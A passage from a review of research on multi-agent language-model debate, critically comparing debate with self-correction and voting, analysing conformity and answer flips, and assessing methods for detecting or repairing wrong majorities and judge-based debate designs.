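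In every row but the first, the agents are already within six points of the limit, so more rounds at the same rates would change little. Ministral's 70.0% may again include answers that were cut off.

Agents sometimes abandon right answers even without debate. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in debate and 6.2% when they worked alone, so most of the losses in debate look like ordinary inconsistency rather than the influence of peers.

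### What the conformity rate counts

Bertalanič and Fortuna define conformity as abandoning one's own reasoning for the most common answer among peers. In practice, they seem to count every agent that gives the most common answer, including agents that join a correct majority and agents that held the answer all along. The conformity rate for Qwen on GSM-Hard is 73.4%, but 73% of its agents ended on the same answer even when they exchanged no messages.

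Two smaller tests in the same paper show that the conformity rate can be misleading. Teams of the larger Qwen2.5-32B had a conformity rate of 95.4% on GSM-Hard, but their agents abandoned right answers 0.0% of the time. Teams of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a conformity rate of 97.4% on MMLU-Hard in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answers. The rise in agreement from 73.0% to 83.5% is better evidence of peer influence because it comes from comparing debate with agents working alone.

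When each Qwen agent received responses from two randomly chosen peers instead of nine, the conformity rate barely fell on GSM-Hard, from 73.4% to 69.4%, and fell from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that a little exposure is enough to make agents conform. But the conformity rate also counts agents that already agreed, so it could hardly have fallen much further.

With two peers, Qwen scored 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard, about the same as with nine, and used less than half the tokens. Neither version scored as high as self-correction.

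### Right answers that lose the vote

The oracle gap is how often at least one agent has the right answer, minus how often the group's final answer is right. If some agent is right on 75 of 100 questions and the vote on 60, the gap is 15 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute large gaps in debate to conformity. Their appendices make it possible to check this, because they also report how often at least one agent was right under self-correction. These are the gaps after the last round, in percentage points:

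| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 5.7 | 9.3 or 4.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 32.3 | 18.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 24.3 | 41.7 |

(Two of their tables disagree about Qwen's self-correction on GSM-Hard, hence the two figures.)

The gap is larger without debate on all of MMLU-Hard and for Llama on GSM-Hard. A large gap therefore doesn't by itself show that debate discards right answers. It can also mean that the agents still disagree, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is right. On a question with four options, at least one of ten agents guessing at random would pick the right letter 94% of the time, so many of the "discarded" answers on MMLU-Hard may be lucky guesses.

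GSM-Hard is a better test of whether correct answers get lost, because agents are unlikely to guess a large number correctly. At least one of Llama's ten first answers was correct on 45.3% of questions. This rose to 48.7% after debate and 54.7% after self-correction. Debate caused no net loss of correct answers here, but it added fewer new ones than self-correction did.

For Ministral, the figure fell from 57.0% to 53.0% in debate and rose to 67.0% under self-correction. Across the three runs, self-correction succeeded and debate failed in 100 cases, and in 56 of them most of the agents had started with the right answer. The answer limit probably cut off many of Ministral's replies; otherwise, these results would be strong evidence against debate.

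### Confidence and short messages

Agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but these scores were of little use. After debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents averaged 98.1% confidence and 14.4% accuracy. They were still overconfident after self-correction, averaging 97.9% confidence and 37.3% accuracy. Before any exchange, 78.5% to 95.6% of scores were exactly 100, depending on the model.

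Debate made the confidence scores even less informative. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate. The difference shrank in all six comparisons. A filter that relies on the stated confidence of untrained models like these would have little information for telling right answers from wrong ones.

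The design may also have made it hard for agents to check one another. Qwen's replies averaged about 240 tokens in the last round on GSM-Hard, but with explanations cut to 140, an agent could see a peer's conclusion without seeing all the steps. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested longer answers but not longer messages, so their results may understate what debate can do when agents read complete solutions.

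### How far the results extend

Five of the six rows are based on only 100 questions. The significance tests treat three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. In three runs on MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% with debate, and 68%, 64% and 68% with self-correction. Without the third run, self-correction's average lead falls from six points to two. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored slightly higher than self-correction, at 61.7% against 60.0%.

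Debate did better in two other tests:

- A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same mixed team scored 48.0% with debate and 54.5% without. A team of Qwen and Llama agents lost to self-correction on both tests.
- Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debate, compared with 87.0% for self-correction and 86.0% for a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, self-correction 73.6% and the vote 73.0%.

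Each is a small test on 100 questions. They don't rule out that reasoning models or the right mixture of models can use messages that the three main models couldn't.

A single agent also did well on MMLU-Hard when it could write a longer answer. With ten times the token limit and instructions to check its work, one Qwen agent scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, the same score as ten self-correcting agents and six points higher than debate. On GSM-Hard it scored only 43.5%, well below both.

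### Giving voting the same budget

Self-correction used fewer tokens than debate and scored higher, so the difference in tokens strengthens the case against debate in those experiments. To show that debate helps, a test must compare it with a method that uses at least as much computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind by repeating the procedure of Du and colleagues on grade-school word problems. Debate did slightly better than a vote with one answer per agent, but significantly worse than a vote with as many answers as the whole debate produced.

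Counting answers still leaves out the cost of reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers cost as many tokens as a debate with K agents and T rounds:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the answers written and the second the messages read. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 35 independent answers, although the agents write only 15.

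He then tested five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote of 16 answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate. Agents that read messages about other questions scored 55.0%, so relevant messages added at most 1.7 points over irrelevant ones in this sample. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

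Two more papers find little difference between debate and voting at a fixed budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate did better than a single agent but not better than the vote, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, as many wins and losses cancelled out.

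### Budgets at which debate wins

The main evidence for debate comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about 20 times the compute of one answer. The best scores were 64.3% for one answer, 68.7% for self-consistency with ten answers, and 70.0% for debate with four agents and two rounds.

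A related method, mixture-of-agents, reached 71.4%. Several agents answer, each later layer of agents combines the previous layer's answers into new ones, and a last agent writes the final answer. The agents don't keep the earlier exchanges in their prompts, so the prompts don't grow with each layer as they do in a long debate.

Debate's lead over voting is 1.3 percentage points (13 questions in 1,000), and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose the best of many set-ups using the same questions they scored them on, which favours methods with more settings to try. They argue that the pattern holds across similar set-ups, another benchmark and a smaller model. That makes the result more credible, particularly for mixture-of-agents, which has the larger lead.

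The way they measure compute also favors debate. They estimate running time instead of counting tokens, and their formulas imply that the 70B model takes at least 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. By that measure, four agents debating for two rounds use roughly as much compute as nine independent answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's token formula, with r = 0.5, the debate uses as much as 14 independent answers. Self-consistency had levelled off at about ten answers, though, so a few more would probably not have closed the gap.

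Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets up to three times that of a single answer. They also found that a single agent scored lower after refining its own answer than on its first attempt. Self-correction may therefore have succeeded in *The Cost of Consensus* partly because ten agents voted and their first answers were weak.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied a stricter budget, in which one token limit covers everything an agent reads and writes. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 300, and each message takes 250. An agent working alone has 1,700 tokens left for reasoning. One that reads three messages from peers has 950, and one that reads six has 200, which may be too few to finish a solution.

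Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 settings tested, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The difference was largest when the limit was tight and almost vanished when it was loose. Wunderlich and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They gave each agent its own context, so reading didn't compete with reasoning, which helps explain why their result differed.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies, including those of Choi and colleagues and Wunderlich and colleagues. Multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or other single-agent methods with a matched resource. They had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but they tied with or lost to a vote in 53 of those. They scored higher on average only in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues, where the comparison was at roughly equal cost. Six of the nine studies were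 sceptical audits, so the average doesn't represent the whole literature.

Developers of new methods tend to report better results. *WISE* (2025) describes a debate between different models that gained more than voting or self-consistency on a multimodal test at a similar compute budget. The gain may reflect a real benefit of mixing models, but the method's own developers reported it.

Evidence on stronger models is thin. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tests models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that require linking several facts. A single agent was the best default when thinking tokens were equal, except at budgets too small for any real reasoning. The result is less decisive than the title suggests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit found that the multi-agent systems in that study trailed by only 0.7 points on average and led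 in 32 of 96 comparisons. None of these equal-budget tests uses the leading models of 2026.

### When agents have different information or tools

In most of these tests, every agent sees the same question, so agents can't give each other new evidence, although their messages can still save work or point out a mistake. Debate should have a clearer advantage when each agent has only part of the evidence.

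Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on a choice among four candidates. All five agents saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also had some of the private facts that favoured the right one. Debate picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time, and a vote of 30 separate answers did so 1.0% of the time. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. All five debating agents mentioned all their private facts on only 6% of questions.

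Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on tasks that require tools, such as browsing the web or fixing software. They matched compute across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Relative to a single agent, team results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis, where a coordinator could divide the work, to a 70.0% loss on planning, where each step depends on the ones before. Teams whose agents talk directly to one another, the arrangement closest to debate, gained 9.2% on web browsing.

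Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

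## Records of debates: who changes position, and why majorities go wrong

Final scores show whether a group did better after debating, but not why any agent changed its answer. Records of every answer in every round help separate changes caused by peers from changes that agents would have made alone.

### Agents change many answers without hearing from anyone

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which left 5,200 individual answers to follow. Each agent then answered again in three trials, starting from its own first answer each time. It saw nothing from its peers in one trial, only their answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

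Agents changed 37% of their answers even when they saw nothing from their peers. Of the 3,277 answers they kept in that condition, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer once they saw what their peers had chosen. They switched another 487 (14.9%) only when they could also read their peers' reasoning.

| What led to the change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
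| Answering again alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Also reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents gained a net 275 right answers when they answered again alone and a net 54 when they saw their peers' answers. Those that switched only after reading the reasoning had a net loss of 20, which is small enough to be chance.

Agents made 2,436 changes after seeing their peers' answers, and in 55% of these cases the same agent had also changed its answer when alone. Counting every change as conformity could therefore make peers' influence look more than twice as large as it was.

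The 29.3% is probably still too high, because each agent had only one solo trial in which to change its answer. On another test, three first attempts under identical conditions gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent that kept its answer in the solo trial might therefore have changed it in a second one. If such an agent switched to a peer's answer by chance in the peer trial, Hao and colleagues counted the switch as conformity.

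The rate of solo changes also depends on the model and the wording of the request. On that other test, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again, and 16.7% changed after a request to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, the solo rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

### Right answers pull harder, but numbers matter more

In the GPT-4o debates, right answers were somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support among their peers. After seeing their peers' choices, 33.1% of wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of right agents switched to a wrong one. The martingale model of debate rules out this kind of asymmetry. Corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and test, but the evidence for an asymmetry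 was clear only in this one.

Agents with wrong answers often had no right answer to adopt. Of the agents that had kept a wrong answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a correct majority.

Hao and colleagues also used the answer key to choose what an agent's four peers would say. With no correct peers, the agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore had little influence when the other three were wrong.

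The group's majority answers were no more accurate when agents read each other's reasoning than when each agent revised alone. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 45.9% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning and 42.2% of the time after revising alone. But the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions with both methods. Compared with self-correction, full debate turned 107 wrong group answers right and 107 right ones wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

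### How a majority becomes unanimous

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) followed debates over more rounds. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral and political values, and safety, and 1,700 of them have a reference answer. Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B gave a first answer and then revised it three times. On a subset of 600 questions, they continued for twelve rounds. Other agents went through the same rounds in isolation, correcting their own answers.

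Batra and colleagues tested when a peer's message takes effect by making agents choose an answer after reading the messages but before writing any reasoning. They looked only at cases where the agent later changed its answer. In Qwen's debates, 65.4% of these early choices already matched the new answer, compared with 22.3% when agents worked alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Much of the reasoning agents write after reading their peers' messages may therefore justify a choice they have already made.

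One check on this result is harder to interpret than Batra and colleagues suggest. When they inserted reasoning about a different question before the forced choice, the gap between debate and self-correction almost vanished, mainly because the figure for agents working alone rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The figure for debate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so most of the early matches remained despite the unrelated text.

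They also separated the parts of a message by measuring how it changed the odds that an agent would choose its peer's answer over its own. With Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. (Reasoning with the last line removed can still give away the answer.)

Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier reply also multiplied the odds in favour of that text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. All three models gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its status. They gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description.

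Debate changed the groups' accuracy very little but made agreement on wrong answers more common:

| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus self-correction | Unanimous groups that kept the answer of an initial 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama | +0.5 points | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

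The gain for Llama could be zero. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for computation, but it uses only the three first answers, while the debaters produced twelve answers. Even if the small gains were certain, they would therefore be hard to credit to debate.

After debate, groups of Qwen agents were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of their errors had no dissenting agent to warn the user. When a group of Qwen or Llama agents began with a wrong majority, debate ended in unanimous support for that wrong answer 76% of the time. Without any exchange between agents, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

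These majorities were usually wrong before the debate began, and debate then removed the dissent. With Qwen and Gemma, groups that ended up unanimous kept the initial majority's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

The effective number of agents fell accordingly. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. The corresponding error correlations were 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it.

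The effective number is almost inevitably low when 94% to 99% of the groups are unanimous. It would be just as low if most of them had agreed on the right answer, so a low number isn't harmful in itself. Direct evidence of harm at this stage is limited. Qwen's groups were unanimously wrong on 40.0% of the disputed questions after twelve rounds of debate and 20.9% after self-correction, but this comparison covers only about 45 groups.

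Between rounds 6 and 11, the agents generated about eight million tokens, but the results changed by only half a point.

### Why opinions seem to move less

Qian found much less movement on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Each committee had two or three members, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. In every turn, a member replied to a peer, stated how far it agreed with that peer's message, and gave its current answer to the survey question.

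The members strongly agreed with 70.7% to 96.3% of messages, depending on the committee, when told to seek common ground, but with only 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test each position. Yet their last choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

One question is whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that it does. Terra then criticised two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

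Qian also secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose its peer's central conclusion. The share of replies in which the other member strongly agreed fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but members changed their choice only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%. The opposition also weakened Qwen's support for its own earlier explanation, from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale.

When a peer pushed back and a member then strongly agreed with that peer, the member switched its choice every time in the committees made up of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed committees. Each figure covers only 16 to 20 turns.

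These findings are compatible with those of Batra and colleagues, partly because the questions differ. An agent that finds a mistake in its arithmetic has a reason to change its answer, but on an opinion question, an agent can accept that one of its arguments was bad and still hold the same view for other reasons. Qian suggests that members rarely encountered considerations that were new to them because they all worked from the same prompt and had similar knowledge.

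The two studies also measure different things. Agents can keep most of their first answers even when every debate ends in agreement. Suppose three agents split two to one on 25 of 100 questions and agree on the rest. If every dissenter joins the majority, the agents end up unanimous on all 100 questions but have kept 275 of their 300 first answers, or 91.7%.

The difference between facts and opinions can't be the whole explanation, because Batra and colleagues also tested questions without a right answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, but by 20 on academic reasoning. Small models may change position more easily than those in Qian's committees, or the way the debates were run may explain the difference.

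### Models of how opinions settle

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) compares three rules for how an agent's confidence changes from round to round. Under the DeGroot rule, each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours' average. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule adds a pull back towards the agent's own first opinion. Under both of these rules, the probability that an agent gives a particular answer always stays between the lowest and highest starting values in the group.

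In real debates, confidence in the right answer sometimes rose above every starting value. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed position that keeps pulling on the agent but never appears in its messages. If an agent hears one neighbour, its new opinion is

new x = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b),

where x is its current opinion, y is the neighbour's, b is the anchor, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. Suppose the agents start by giving the right answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The most confident one hears the agent at 0.5, and its anchor is at 0.9. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.34, it moves to 0.6 − 0.03 + 0.102 = 0.672, which neither of the other rules would allow.

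The rules were tested on ten medical cases. In each case, three agents ranked possible diseases, and each agent heard from only one neighbour. The rules were fitted to some runs and then used to predict the changes in another. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average change. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model scored 0.44 and the simpler rules about 0.05. For Qwen3-32B, the anchor model scored 0.08, slightly below the simpler rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it scored −0.94, far below them.

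The anchor therefore helps predict the answers of one model out of three. Pokharel and Dantu interpret it as the model's internal belief, but it is a number they fitted to the answers, and it may partly reflect what agents gain by trying again. The equation also doesn't require the anchor to be correct. If copies of a model share an anchor at a wrong answer, it can pull the whole group to that answer even when one copy starts out right.

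### Detecting a debate that is going wrong

Keeping agents from following their peers prevents corrections as well as errors. Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity without using the correct answers. Agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, instead look for signs that a debate has failed. They calculate three kinds of uncertainty from the recorded answers:

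- **Within agents:** how often agents change their answers between rounds, combined with how many end on a different answer from their first.
- **Between agents:** the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over all rounds. If five agents split three to two, six of the ten pairs disagree, so that round scores 0.6.
- **In the group's answer:** the average of three scores, which measure how widely the answers are spread, whether the agents still disagree at the end, and how often removing one agent would change the result.

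Tang and colleagues ran debates among five different models. On grade-school word problems, the uncertainty in the group's answer averaged 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right.

This warning is useful when agents disagree in the debates that go wrong, but a group that is wrong and unanimous from start to finish scores zero on all three measures. Debates among copies of one model often end in unanimous errors, so the warning would probably be less useful for them than for Tang and colleagues' mixed groups.

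A system that uses these measures to reject uncertain debates might also reject one in which the agents corrected their mistakes. In the arithmetic example adapted from Du and colleagues, three agents start with three different answers, and then all give the right one. If they keep it for another round, the disagreement between pairs averages 0.33, about twice the average in Tang and colleagues' five-agent debates on word problems. Two of the three agents also change their answers, which adds to the uncertainty within agents.

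Tang and colleagues also use the measures to train agents. They reward agents for keeping their answers, agreeing with one another and reaching a clear result, and separately reward them when the group's vote is right. With five agents, accuracy on the word problems rose from 68.4% to 92.3%.

That starting score is surprisingly low. In the masking tests by Tian and colleagues, three copies of the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% on grade-school word problems in ordinary debate, without this training. Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing a poor setup.

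The figures for different levels of uncertainty also don't fit the main results. Tang and colleagues report gains of 2.1 points on the least uncertain questions and 18.3 on the most uncertain. Yet the gains with five agents average 19.0 points over the three tests, and an average over all questions can't be higher than the gain in the group that improved most.

Another risk of their reward is that agents lose only the part for being right if they immediately agree on a wrong answer and never change it. An agent that holds out against a wrong majority lowers the reward for agreement until it persuades the rest.

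### Deciding when to overturn a majority

Minority Sentinel is the statistical classifier that He and colleagues applied to their split votes. It leaves the debate alone and changes only how the votes count. It works as follows:

1. In each round of debate, the three agents state whether they changed their answer and why.
2. If they end in agreement, that answer stands.
3. If they split two to one, a program records 22 features of the debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, including the minority's persistence and the endorsements each side received. Four describe the votes, and eight come mostly from GPT-4o, which assesses both sides' reasoning without seeing the correct answer.
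4. The classifier, made of many small decision trees and trained on other split votes, estimates the probability that the minority is right.
5. The program overturns the majority if that probability is above a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the six tests.

Minority Sentinel correctly overturned the majority on 39 of the 175 questions where the minority was right, and wrongly overturned it on 9 others. The net gain was 30 correct answers out of 1,754 questions, or 1.71 percentage points. It was most useful on grade-school word problems, where all 11 reversals were correct.

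The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, because He and colleagues chose each test's threshold using the same predictions they then scored. A high enough threshold prevents any reversal, so choosing thresholds this way could almost always avoid a net loss, which makes the positive result on all six tests weak evidence. With the best single threshold for all tests, the gain was 1.08 points, but they chose that threshold using the same data too.

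In three of the nine wrong reversals, the question had more than one reasonable reading. In the other six, the majority was right and had argued reasonably, but the minority was persistent, confident or seemingly original. Seven of the nine involved science and mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini was the lone dissenter in six of the nine, and it had been instructed to be rigorous and resist conformity. Its persistence may have come from those instructions, but the classifier could treat it as a sign that the agent was right.

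### Auditing the step where solutions part

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which examines what the agents disagree about. AgentAuditor splits each agent's solution into short steps and arranges them in a tree. Similar steps from different agents share a branch, and the tree divides where their steps differ.

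At each point where the agents' reasoning splits, a language model acting as auditor reads the steps they had in common and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the facts, the logic, the question's constraints and any unstated assumptions, then chooses a branch. The program can keep more than one branch in case an early choice was wrong.

In Du and colleagues' arithmetic question, one branch would begin with 23 × 6 = 138 and another with 4 + 23 = 27. The auditor would only have to decide which operation comes first, no matter how many agents supported each branch.

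Yang and colleagues also train the auditor on pairs of branches, one right and one wrong. The right branch sometimes has more agents supporting it and sometimes fewer, so the auditor can't succeed by always choosing the more popular one. This training requires questions with known answers.

Replacing the majority vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across four tests and four ways of organising the agents. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a model that read the complete solutions and chose between them.

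Yang and colleagues report results separately for right majorities and right minorities. These can be set beside He and colleagues' results:

| Method and test | Right minorities rescued | Right majorities overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel, six tests | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o reading the same debates | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| AgentAuditor, word problems | 65.4% | 2.7% |
| Model reading complete solutions, word problems | 6.7% | 10.4% |
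| AgentAuditor, contest mathematics | 81.8% | 8.3% |
| Model reading complete solutions, contest mathematics | 72.7% | 16.7% |

(The top two rows cover only split votes and treat the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong. Yang and colleagues' figures may include unanimous votes, so each method is best compared with the model tested beside it.)

Whether a repair helps depends on how often majorities are already right. On the word problems, AgentAuditor improves accuracy if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right. On contest mathematics, the threshold is about once for every ten. With Qwen-7B, the majority vote after debate already scored 93.6% on word problems, and AgentAuditor raised this by less than half a percentage point.

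The tree may also hide the mistake it is meant to expose. AgentAuditor compares steps by similarity of meaning, so it may merge "23 × 6 = 138" with the very similar "23 × 6 = 128". The auditor would then never compare the two results at that step.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAuditor can't recover an answer that no agent proposed. In He and colleagues' debates, no agent ended with the right answer on 15.7% of questions, so even a perfect method for choosing among the final answers would have got those questions wrong.

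## Experiments in which a judge decides between debaters

When a judge decides a debate, criticism of a mistake can work even if the debater who made the mistake never concedes. But the judge may know less than either debater, so the outcome depends heavily on the debaters' instructions.

### Competing, agreeing or filling gaps

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues tested three sets of instructions. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned answer and tries to convince the judge. In consensus-seeking debate, adapted from Du and colleagues' procedure, the debaters revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, which Chen and colleagues propose, each debater still defends an answer but must point out what the other missed and accept its correct points.

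Two debaters, running different models, argued over whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The judge ran the same model as the first debater. The responses came from the ReaLMistake test set, which has 140 for each of three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets certain requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and saying whether a factual question can be answered.

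Precision, P, is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error. Recall, R, is the share of faulty responses that get flagged. The F2 score combines them but gives more weight to recall, because a missed error usually matters more than a false alarm:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

A checker with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.64. With the two values swapped, it scores 0.82. These are the average F2 scores over the three tasks, multiplied by 100:

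| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
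| Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored lower than the better model alone for all six pairs of models. Chen and colleagues report losses of 14 to 45 points for four pairs in a graph caption, but the scores in their table show losses of 18 to 57 points for five pairs and 2 points for the sixth. Recall fell sharply in the pairs they examined more closely, meaning judges missed many errors. In the transcripts, competing debaters misread the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Debaters seeking consensus often repeated each other, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

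Part of the difference arises because collaborative debate starts only if the two models' first answers differ, whereas competitive debate covers every response. In competitive debate, one model has to argue that there is no error even if both models find one. Chen and colleagues tried skipping debates in the competitive version too when the models already agreed, and its scores rose. For every pair of models, however, they stayed below the scores of collaborative debate, even when the collaborative debaters had to debate every response.

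The choice of judge also mattered much more in competitive debate than in collaborative debate. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B swapped places, the competitive score changed by 23.8 points and the collaborative score by 0.1.

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with the first four pairs. Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6. Collaborative debate also beat the better single model by 2.1 to 2.6 points with three pairs, but lost to it by 1.5 with the other. The gain seems to require different models, since two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 in collaborative debate and one copy scored 82.2 alone.

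However, a checker that flagged every response would have a higher average F2 than any of these debates. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so its precision would be about 0.62 and its recall 1, for an F2 of 89.2. Human checkers average only 89.4. (The human averages for F1 and F2 are swapped in the results table.) On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, flagging everything scores 76.8, and only one of the six pairs scores higher with collaborative debate, at 78.0.

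A higher F2 may therefore mean only that the judge flagged more responses. An independent rating of the claims in the transcripts is better evidence that collaboration improves the arguments. When the two models initially disagreed, collaborative debates had the largest share of claims rated as supported, and competitive debates had the largest share rated as contradicted.

### Quotation checks and self-audits

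Collaborative debate includes safeguards against bad arguments. When a debater quotes the task's requirements, a program searches them for the exact words and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is warned that unverified quotations may not be trustworthy. In a self-audit, each debater names one way its own argument could be wrong. It also states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

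An exact match proves only that the quoted words appear in the text. Suppose the requirements ask for a problem whose answer is "a whole number below 100", and GPT-4 writes one whose answer is 120. A debater can quote "a whole number", claim that the response meets the requirement and pass the check. If its opponent correctly mentions the limit of 100 but misquotes the wording, the program labels that quotation as unverified.

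Chen and colleagues removed the safeguards one by one from debates between Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Removing the quotation check lowered the average F2 score from 86.20 to 86.15, and removing the confidence scores and self-audits as well lowered it to 85.58. Most of collaborative debate's lead must therefore come from the rest of its design.

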